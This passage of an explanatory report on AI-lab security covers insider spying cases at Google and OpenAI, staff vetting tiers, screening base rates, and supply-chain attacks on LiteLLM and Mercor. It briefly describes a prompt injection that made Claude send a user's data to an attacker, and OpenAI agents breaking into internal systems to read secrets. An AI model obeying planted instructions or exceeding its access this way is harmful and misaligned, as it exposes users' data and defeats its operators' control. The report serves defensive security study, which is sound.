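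Cathedral gained access to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and workplace messages about advanced models. Anthropic says Cathedral reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral did not reach source code or weights. Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's reporting, Anthropic disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed the repairs, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

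The companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it followed industry practice and looked at as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious, and thought Anthropic could have handled its outside suppliers better.

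The researchers failed for several days against Anthropic's own software, then succeeded within half a day through its suppliers' software. In TechRadar's version, they also switched from working by hand to using AI agents, so some of the difference in speed may be due to the agents rather than to weaker software.

OpenAI has since hired both teams. In November 2026 it announced that Cathedral would help test its defences. Zhang says in *Partnering with OpenAI* that Hacktron will give priority to OpenAI's connections with third-party services. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* reports that OpenAI also raised its rewards for critical flaws more than fourfold. The company had already taken a quarter of its production engineers off their projects to look for security problems. Brockman said they found and fixed "a number of serious issues".

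### When the model is the weak point

Two successful break-ins do not establish how often the easiest route bypasses the model, because both teams specialise in finding software flaws and researchers who fail to break in have little to publish.

An attack can also pass through the model without the model being the weak point. In the Hacktron case, Codex received an instruction from its owner's account and carried it out. A safer model would probably have done the same, because the request was harmless and appeared to come from an employee. SecurityWeek describes a separate Codex flaw that could have exposed GitHub tokens, and that flaw was also in the software around the model.

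For some adversaries, though, the model is the obvious target. Someone who wants only its abilities doesn't need to steal the weights, because a customer account is enough to collect answers for training a rival model or to try to talk the model into giving dangerous help. If a model reads outside text, an adversary can also attack it with prompt injection, which is planted text that the model treats as an instruction. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes how a researcher used prompt injection in 2025 to make Claude send a user's private data to the researcher's account. Even then, the data could leave only because the list of permitted destinations included a service that the researcher could also use.

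An attack can also start without an outside adversary. In 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into the company's internal systems and read stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A map that starts only from outsiders would miss that path, so the lab should also treat any agent with tools as a possible starting point.

For each path, the managers can ask whether it would still work if the model always behaved as its makers intended. The side route through the meeting recorder would, so training a better-behaved model would not close that route. The hospital's chatbot is different. It reads whatever patients type and can open their records, so if a patient could persuade it to open somebody else's file, the model would be the easiest way in. The hospital could make the chatbot harder to persuade, but letting it open only the signed-in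 patient's file would be more dependable.

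## Vetting staff and detecting insiders

An employee starts partway along the attack path. An engineer who works on the training code has already passed the login checks that would stop an outsider, so the first steps in the calculation have a success probability of 1. An insider is someone who misuses legitimate access or whom an adversary induces to misuse it. If the engineer becomes one, the company depends on somebody noticing.

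### Why people betray an employer

Intelligence officers often sum up the motives for spying as MICE: money, ideology, coercion and ego. Money seems to have been enough for Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter employee who gave Saudi Arabia private information about its critics. Prosecutors said he received hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a court sentenced him to 42 months in prison, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished. Ideology includes loyalty to a country or to a cause, which in an AI company might be the belief that nobody should keep a powerful model private. Coercion can mean blackmail over a debt or an affair, or threats to relatives living under the adversary's government. Ego can make an employee whose manager has passed them over vulnerable to an admiring stranger.

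AI companies also have to worry about employees who take confidential information with them to a better job. Staff move often between rival firms, and the Journal notes that OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files with them. An engineer might copy some notes because they are useful, and decide to hand them over only after getting an offer from a company that could use them. Nobody recruited this engineer as a spy, and a background check at hiring would have found nothing. Aviv Nahum, who runs a start-up that sells insider detection, told the Journal that checking someone's identity and trusting them afterwards can miss threats that develop over time.

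OpenAI trains its staff to recognise approaches from spies. In one scenario, a stranger with a child keeps turning up at a playground where an employee takes their own child, and the small talk drifts towards the employee's work. Other sessions cover offers of money and the use of romance or sex. The company also tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens when they work on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case an adversary has recruited a cleaner. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. Such training can protect honest employees and prompt them to report suspicious approaches, but it does little about an employee who has already decided to help an adversary.

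### From the job interview to the last day

An insider programme aims to combine facts that different departments hold. The personnel department may know that an engineer has quarrelled with a manager, while the security team knows that the same engineer has begun downloading unusual files. Either fact alone usually means nothing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for one programme to coordinate information security, personnel security, physical security, legal staff and human resources. The US government guidance it builds on cites evidence that workplace conflict precedes some insider crimes. The guidance also warns that using personnel files to detect insiders raises privacy concerns, which is one reason to involve lawyers.

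At hiring, the employer confirms the applicant's identity, past jobs and qualifications, speaks to referees and asks about outside businesses. It also decides how much access the job needs. During employment, it logs what employees copy, requires them to report second jobs, and repeats the checks when someone moves to a more sensitive post. Employees need somewhere to report a threat or a debt without expecting to lose their jobs, because someone being blackmailed is easier to control if they have nowhere to go for help.

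On an employee's last day, the employer closes their accounts and collects their equipment. It should also review their file transfers going back months, because a careful thief may have finished taking files well before the final week.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google had many of these measures when Linwei Ding, a software engineer, stole secrets from it. According to the US Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), the company logged file transfers and limited the network access of staff who travelled to China. Its analysts looked for oddities, such as an employee's badge opening a door in one place while their account logged in from another. Google restricted access to the secrets to employees who needed them for their work, including Ding.

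Ding joined in May 2019 and wrote software that helped graphics chips run efficiently in Google's data centres. From May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023, he uploaded confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account. Before uploading it, he copied the text into a note-taking app and saved the notes as PDFs, which prosecutors say helped him avoid immediate detection. The first indictment cited more than 500 files. The expanded charges, summarised in the US Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* (2025), put the total above 1,000.

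Within weeks of the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent five months in China from late October 2022 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, to build software for training large AI models. He did not tell Google about either company.

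On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google detected it. On December 8 he told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. According to the indictment quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024), a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his American office on December 4, 6 and 8 while Ding was in China. Ding had asked the colleague to do this so that he would appear to be at work.

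| Sign | When it appeared | When Google noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads to a personal account | May 2022 to May 2023 | About December 29, 2023 |
| Work for Rongshu | From 2022 | Ding never disclosed it |
| Pitch for Zhisuan at a Beijing investor conference | November 24, 2023 | About December 29, 2023 |
| Uploads to a second account | December 2, 2023 | By December 8, 2023 |
| Badge scans in his absence | December 4, 6 and 8, 2023 | About December 29, 2023 |
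| One-way ticket to Beijing | December 14, 2023 | Google did not know when he booked it |

Ding resigned on December 26. Three days later Google learned of the Beijing pitch, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history, where it found the earlier uploads. The FBI executed a search warrant on January 6, the day before his flight.

Google's best chance to catch Ding sooner came on December 8. It already had the records that exposed his earlier uploads, but it relied on his explanation and signature for another three weeks. Google also alerted him by interviewing him. During the two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, according to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). An investigator who suspects an upload should therefore read the employee's full transfer history before questioning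 them. The need for this is easier to see in hindsight, because many harmless employees also keep copies of their own work.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. To commit economic espionage, a person must intend the theft to benefit a foreign government or know that it will. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on August 20 because there was not enough evidence of that intent or knowledge. Ding did not apply to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai until late 2023, months after the uploads behind the charges.

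On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Sources disagree on the fine, which is $25,000 in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* (2026) and $2,500 in Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

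### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in a room where executives met each other and briefed government officials. The same model sells for $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, and the company fired him. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have yet to prove their account at trial.

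Their complaint alleges that Alfozan asked an internal productivity tool where the company's leaders and outside partners met. Between September 24 and 30, somebody also used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask how to build, hide and remotely access a recorder. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan nearby around the time prosecutors believe he planted the device. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room. On October 5 it filmed him looking behind the television, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* (2026). That day, security staff opened his bag, which he had left unattended in another room, and found his identity card and a similar recorder.

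OpenAI says it used its own AI product to work out where the device came from and who planted it, but has not explained how. The hidden camera and the bag would be strong evidence without any AI. Unlike Google's interview with Ding, the camera also let the company gather evidence without warning its suspect.

| Alleged sign | When it appeared | When somebody noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about leaders' and partners' meetings | By September 2026 | During the investigation |
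| Chatbot questions about building a recorder | September 24 to 30 | During the investigation |
| Recorder behind the television | About September 28 | September 30 |
| Return to the room, and a second recorder in his bag | October 5 | The same day |
| Recordings on his laptop | September | Prosecutors described them in November |

The recording may have begun well before September 28, in which case the device was discovered late. Prosecutors later said they had found more than 160 hours of recordings on Alfozan's laptop, covering dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* (2026), a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting. They also allege that he uploaded some of the files to Dropbox, made transcripts with AI and sorted them by date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who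 secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors say Alfozan searched for details of OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, the country's state-backed AI company, and was in contact with the minister. They also say a member of the royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12. But in an October filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors left open whether he wanted to help a foreign government, his own business prospects or both.

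Alfozan is charged only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. His first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character", said the flight was booked in advance and urged people not to judge Alfozan by his nationality. The defence has since described him as an overly curious tinkerer. No court or government agency has publicly found that a state directed him. In November his lawyers wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to a CNBC passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over.

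Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held on October 19 as a flight risk, even though the Saudi consulate had offered to cover his bail and refuse him travel documents. On November 24, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a hearing was scheduled for December 3. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as January 20, 2027.

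The useful signs appeared after the two men were hired. Both would probably have passed an ordinary background check. Ding had worked for several Silicon Valley companies, and Alfozan had a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had worked at Meta for five years.

### Five tiers of staff

The SL5 Standard, a preliminary draft from March 2026, tries to match the scrutiny of staff to their level of access. Under the standard, an employer gives every post one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the most sensitive model weights.

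| Level | Checks | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Detailed disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement and acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Same form, closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and referees | Give notice of travel; accept two-person approval |
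| SenL-5 | Same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

Employers repeat the checks every 18 months for staff at the lowest level and every 13 months for those at the highest. They also repeat them whenever someone moves up a level or monitoring raises a concern. Everyone fills in the same long form, so even a receptionist would disclose a good deal about their private life.

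Under the standard, two people must approve critical operations on the weights, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Requiring two people makes it much less likely that everyone involved is a spy. If 5 of 5,000 employees are spies, one person chosen at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy, but the chance that two people chosen at random are both spies is about 1 in 1.25 million.

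In practice, though, pairs aren't random, because a spy can choose a friendly or careless partner. Ding found a colleague willing to scan his badge just by asking. The guidance behind the standard suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. The rule also covers only a narrow set of actions. Two-person control of the weights would not have stopped Ding, who copied documents, or Alfozan, who allegedly recorded conversations. Limits on second jobs might not have helped either, because Ding had already signed a Google contract that forbade outside work competing with its business.

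Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against the strongest states. Their form is modeled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use, and it cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's name. The draft leaves open whether companies will need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers to vet staff well enough.

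### When 100 of 104 suspects are innocent

Even a good screening method struggles when spies are rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 5 are spies, and a screen that catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and no company knows how many spies it employs. The screen flags 4 of the 5 spies and about 100 of the 4,995 honest employees:

Share of flags that are real = 4 ÷ (4 + 100) ≈ 3.8%

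A flagged employee is about 38 times as likely to be a spy as an average colleague, but there is still a 96% chance that the employee is innocent. The screen also misses one spy, who passes along with 4,895 honest people. If the company had no spies, the screen would still produce about 100 flags, so a long list of suspects does not show that anybody has infiltrated the company.

| Screen | People flagged | Spies among them | Share real |
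|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 2% | 104 | 4 | 3.8% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 2% | 105 | 5 | 4.8% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 14 | 4 | 29% |

Cutting a screening test's false alarms to a tenth makes a flagged person more than seven times as likely to be a spy, while catching every spy barely changes that likelihood. A company choosing between screening products should therefore ask first how often each one flags honest people.

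The calculation is also a reason to investigate in stages. If a full inquiry takes 100 hours, investigating all 104 flags that way would occupy five investigators for a year. One investigator could spend two hours on existing records for each flag and finish the list in about five weeks. Most flags would probably have an ordinary explanation, such as a new project or an approved trip, and the company can keep interviews and suspensions for the few that remain. Treating every flag as an accusation would wrong about 25 honest people for every spy, so at the first stage a flag is only a reason to read the logs.

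A second check with the same accuracy, applied only to the 104, would on average leave about three spies and two honest employees, provided the two checks' errors are unrelated. If the first flags frequent foreign travel and the second flags foreign contacts, an honest employee with parents abroad will probably fail both. Adding the second check also lets more spies through, because the two together catch only 64% of them.

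Repeating the screen also adds false alarms. If the company runs the original screen every year and its errors are unrelated from one year to the next, it will flag nearly 10% of honest staff at least once in five years, or about 480 people. This supports concentrating close monitoring on small groups, as the SL5 tiers do. Among 100 weight custodians, the same screen would produce about two false alarms a year, which the company could investigate properly.

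### The dispute over nationality

According to the Journal report, several Trump administration officials think AI companies create a security weakness by employing Chinese nationals, and allege that some pass secrets to Beijing. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wants compulsory background checks and perhaps hiring rules like those for aerospace and defence firms. He is "90% sure" that Chinese spies are already inside both companies, an opinion he gives in NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* (2026). Randy Watt told the Journal that one arrest implies half a dozen undiscovered spies, but this is a guess, and his firm sells security assessments.

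The best argument for considering nationality is that a government can recruit staff by coercion. It can threaten an engineer's parents if they live within its reach, and it may have legal power over its citizens abroad.

Nationality is a very poor screen, however. Suppose 1,000 of the company's 5,000 employees are foreign nationals. Even if all five spies were among them, excluding the whole group would remove 199 honest employees for every spy. The adversary could then try to bribe a citizen instead; Abouammo, the Twitter employee, was a US citizen.

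It also matters whether a hiring limit covers permanent residents. American export rules for defence technology generally treat them like citizens. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, before his first upload, and Alfozan in 2020, before OpenAI hired him, so a limit copied from those rules would not have excluded either man. A citizens-only rule would have, but it would also have excluded many researchers the companies rely on. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Some of the people American companies turned away would presumably work for their Chinese competitors.

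Critics also point to the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to pursue economic espionage and trade-secret theft. In December 2021, journalists at MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and 148 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial, though many other cases were still open, often because the defendant was abroad. Only 19 of the 77 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against trade-secret theft. Other cases accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or affiliations, and several of those collapsed. When the department ended the programme, it said its review had found no racial bias in the prosecutions but acknowledged that the name had fed a harmful perception of bias.

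The effect on scientists seems to have been considerable. *Caught in the Crossfire*, a 2023 study by Xie and colleagues, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. It found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. But the respondents may have been more worried than those who did not reply, the pandemic had also brought hostility towards Asian Americans, and some who thought about leaving may stay. The study also found that a growing number of such scientists were moving from America to China, though better pay and laboratories there could explain part of the increase.

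Fear among honest staff is unjust, and it also weakens a company's security. An engineer who expects suspicion because of their nationality has a reason not to report a stranger's approach or a threat to a relative, and those are the reports an insider programme most needs. Applying the same access limits to everyone in a sensitive job avoids much of this. If the government has specific information about an applicant, it can do more good by sharing it with the company than by telling the company to reject thousands of people from the same country. The partnerships that the White House ordered in June 2026 could provide a way to share it.

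## Checking software suppliers and contractors

A lab cannot interview the strangers who maintain its software or the freelancers who grade its training data, or log what they copy, as it can with its own engineers. Yet some of these outsiders have nearly as much access. An adversary who compromises a supplier can also reach many of its customers at once, often through updates that the customers install themselves.

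SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in Orion's updates. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The spies went on to break into only about 100 companies and nine US government agencies. The operation ran for about nine months before FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, uncovered it in December 2020.

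### From a security scanner to 119,000 downloads

LiteLLM connects programs to AI models from many companies, so it needs the user's key for each company. It often runs on machines that also hold cloud and database passwords.

The March 2026 attack began with one of LiteLLM's own suppliers. LiteLLM's automated build system, which tests and publishes new versions, checked the code with a free security scanner called Trivy. A criminal group known as TeamPCP had compromised Trivy on March 19, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three weaknesses in the build system. The system did not specify which version of Trivy to use, ran every step in one shared environment, and permanently kept the passwords for publishing releases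 in that environment. Trivy did not need those passwords but could read them.

On March 24 the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious releases to PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download packages. They bypassed the build system, so a customer who read the source code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the releases searched for cloud keys, database passwords and similar secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* quotes Kiran Raj of the security firm Endor Labs, who thinks TeamPCP deliberately chose scanners and AI gateways because they run where people keep valuable credentials.

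LiteLLM says the malicious releases were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible because, at its estimate of about 1,700 LiteLLM installs a minute, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 downloads even if every user received a malicious version. Over 152 minutes there would be about 258,000 installs, so roughly 46% of them took whatever version was newest.

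### Four labs and one contractor

One of the victims was Mercor, a start-up that hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data. Its customers include Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete with one another. Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it, along with thousands of other companies, and said it had brought in outside investigators. Its spokesperson would not say whether anybody had accessed customers' or contractors' data, Mint reports.

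Much of the other information about the Mercor breach comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l'IA menacés après une fuite* reports that Lapsus$, an extortion group, offered to sell what it said were 939 gigabytes of Mercor's source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews, which add up to the widely repeated figure of about 4 terabytes. Lapsus$ published samples, including two videos and material that referred to Mercor's internal messages, but samples cannot establish how much was stolen. It is also unclear who carried out the theft. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says the evidence points to TeamPCP, despite the claim by Lapsus$.

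CloudSEK, a security company, estimates the number of other victims at 2,500 organisations, but SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that CloudSEK describes this as reconstructed exposure that needs independent checking. Hudson Rock, another security company, linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The two numbers nearly match, but they may come from the same stolen files. A company could also appear in the archive because of one forgotten test machine. In the SolarWinds case, the spies followed up on fewer than 1% of the customers who installed the update. The LiteLLM malware stole credentials automatically, so a higher proportion of the exposed organisations presumably had real losses, but nobody has counted them.

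Clubic reports that the labs worried more about labelling instructions, criteria for selecting data and training strategies than about personal data. That makes sense because a grader's instruction sheet can show what a lab wants its next model to learn and how the lab decides that one answer is better than another. One Mercor project, code-named Chordus, taught Meta's models to check their answers against several web sources. Such know-how is especially easy to steal because the lab has already written it in plain language for outsiders. Even if a lab divides its secrets among separate teams, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, it can still lose them through a contractor that needs the instructions to do its job.

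The contractors had different worries. A class action over the breach covers more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, so people on Meta's projects could not log their hours. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its training data had leaked, and said the breach did not affect its users' data, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*. Suspending work protects only the secrets that the supplier does not already hold. Continuing is reasonable if the supplier can prove that the intruder has gone, which is hard to do in the first week.

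### The key that nobody cancelled

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German report, the company signed its releases and let only an account tied to one office laptop publish them. Seven months later, attackers published another malicious release.

On May 27, somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the key later used in this attack, which was the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the company's root-cause analysis, which found that the team noticed and removed the file but did not cancel the key. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, which quotes the same analysis, adds that the team had marked the key for cancellation.

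On October 10, 136 days after the mistake, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. The platform's agents proposed code changes with a token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. Proposing changes requires little access, but this token gave control over every repository. The attacker used it to steal similar tokens from two engineers.

LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that staff could send customers fixes every day. Any two engineers could now publish a release if one started it and the other approved it. The attacker got past this two-person rule with two stolen tokens, using one to start the release and the other to approve it. The attacker then used a third account to delete records of the process, Help Net Security reports. Under the original rule, the attacker would also have needed the office laptop or some way around it.

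LiteLLM wrote that its "own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version on October 21, so the signature was genuine, as in the SolarWinds case. PyPI offered the release for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the victim's expense. According to Martin, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26. Australian police have charged two men whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack, but the October attacker remained unidentified.

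Customers may have become more careful between the attacks. The security firm Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, or 2,300 a minute. On that basis, about a fifth of installs during the October attack were of the malicious version, compared with nearly half in March. The comparison is rough because the counts come from different organisations.

### Six precautions

| Precaution | In March | In October | Main cost |
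|---|---|---|---|
| Rank suppliers by access | Could have led LiteLLM to separate the scanner from its publishing passwords | Could have led customers to isolate LiteLLM from their other secrets | A few days of staff time, repeated as access changes |
| Fix versions and delay updates | Keeps the bad scanner out of LiteLLM and the bad releases away from customers | Keeps the bad release away from customers | Later repairs, and someone to manage exceptions |
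| Limit and replace credentials | Denies the scanner the publishing passwords | Makes the key exposed in May useless | Engineering work and occasional outages |
| Keep an inventory | Helps victims find infected machines before thieves use the keys | Same | Constant upkeep |
| Split contractors' work | Reduces what a breach of Mercor can reveal | No effect | Higher prices and more contracts to manage |
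| Rehearse cutting a supplier off | Shortens the time in which stolen keys work | Same | Planned disruption, perhaps a spare supplier |

The imaginary lab ranks its suppliers by what an intruder could read, change or stop after taking over each one. Contract size is a poor guide. Trivy and the public version of LiteLLM are free, so a purchasing department that reviews only large contracts would have missed both. The lab would put its cloud company, its sign-on provider and the software holding its model keys near the top, along with any labelling company that sees its training instructions. The meeting recorder belongs there too, at least until its transcripts no longer contain passwords. Most other suppliers need only a short check.

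### Waiting before an update

A customer can "pin" a package by specifying the exact version to install. A lock file goes further by recording a digital fingerprint of each package, so the installer rejects a file that somebody has replaced under the same name. A label gives weaker protection than a fingerprint. In March, pinned components protected customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the program. In October, the attackers poisoned the container images themselves, including the one labelled "main-stable".

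PyPI also recommends waiting before installing new versions, for example for three days. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM packages within three hours in both attacks, so even a one-day delay would have protected customers who installed from there. It would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, where the spies stayed hidden for months. A delay works best against thieves who grab everything quickly and get noticed, and it depends on someone finding the problem during the wait. PyPI received 13 reports from worried users in March, and some of those users might not have seen the malware in time if everyone had waited. Automated scanning by security companies reduces this problem but does not remove it.

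Waiting too long to update is also risky. LiteLLM 1.82.6 was the last clean release before the March attack, but it had a flaw in how it checked users' keys, which LiteLLM fixed in version 1.83.7. A customer who stayed on the old version to avoid malware would have kept that flaw. PyPI notes that two common update tools let security fixes skip the delay by default. For the highest-ranked suppliers, a person should review those exceptions too, because an attacker who controls a project can describe malware as an urgent fix.

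### Cancelling keys before tidying up

When somebody exposes a key, the owner should cancel it before removing the published copy, because someone may already have copied it. The owner should then test the old key to confirm that it fails. Elon Musk's company xAI made a mistake similar to LiteLLM's. On March 2, 2025, the security company GitGuardian warned an xAI employee about an exposed key that opened at least 60 private or specially trained models. The key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). Warnings about exposed keys should therefore go to a team that can cancel the keys, as well as to the person who exposed them.

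Replacing every key at least every 90 days would have disabled LiteLLM's exposed key by August 25, more than six weeks before the attacker used it. It probably would not have helped in March, when the malicious releases came only five days after Trivy was compromised. Giskard (2026), an AI testing company, lists LiteLLM's failure to replace its credentials after the Trivy compromise among the avoidable mistakes. PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, which gives the build system a short-lived token for each release, so there is no permanent publishing password to steal.

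LiteLLM adopted that system after March, but it could not stop the October attack because the attacker controlled the build system that requested the tokens. Narrower permissions would have helped more. If the agent platform's token had only allowed proposing changes to one repository, the exposed key would not have given the attacker control of all of them. Customers can similarly limit the damage by giving each program its own key and a monthly spending cap.

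### Listing what the system contains

A software bill of materials lists a product's components and their versions, including the components that those components depend on. A security team can use it to find out within minutes which machines to check, though it would not have blocked either attack. The security company Check Point warns that other products include LiteLLM, so it can be running where nobody deliberately installed it, according to Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs*. An organisation that lists only the products it bought will miss those copies.

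An AI system's inventory also needs to include models, datasets and outside services. For each entry, the lab would record where it came from, its fingerprint, who maintains it and which keys it can use. This helps the lab trace a bad component, but the lab needs separate tests to find tampering inside a model or dataset.

In March 2026 several governments' cyber agencies issued joint guidance on AI supply chains, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has its own list of risks and controls. Both cover data, models and infrastructure as well as ordinary software. Such lists help a buyer spot categories it forgot, such as outside datasets, and ranking suppliers by access helps it decide which entries to deal with first. The controls on a checklist also have to keep working. LiteLLM had a strong approval rule until the week of the October attack.

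### Dividing work among contractors

A lab could have one contractor write questions and another grade the answers, so that neither sees the whole training method. Splitting the work requires extra contracts and raises the chance that at least one contractor is breached. Suppose each contractor has a 10% chance of a breach in a year. A lab that uses one contractor has a 10% chance of losing everything it shared. If it divides the material equally among four contractors with independent risks, the chance of at least one breach rises to 34%, while the chance of losing all four parts falls to 0.01%. The average share of the material lost is 10% either way.

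Splitting material among four contractors therefore reduces the expected harm only if a thief gains much less from a part than from the whole. That may be true of a training recipe but not of patients' records, each of which is valuable by itself. The contractors also need to have different weaknesses, because one attack could reach all four if they automatically install the same package.

The lab can try cheaper precautions first. It can stop sending graders background they do not need, have the contractor delete finished projects, and require separate accounts and storage for each customer. Separate accounts and storage matter most at a company such as Mercor, where an intruder might otherwise move from one lab's secrets to those of its competitors.

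### Practising the cut-off

In a rehearsal, the lab blocks a supplier's access, replaces the keys the supplier could reach, and measures how long the lab's services take to recover. Rehearsals often reveal problems, such as a program that still uses an old key or a manager who is the only person allowed to approve the shutdown. In October, the attacker began using stolen cloud keys within hours, so a company that needs two days to replace its keys should consider that too slow.

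The rehearsal should also cover people. A lab that may have to suspend a labelling company needs to know which projects will stop and whether the graders will still get paid. The lab should start with a supplier it can do without for an hour, because a badly planned exercise can cause the outage it was meant to prevent.

### Suppliers that can change or stop a system

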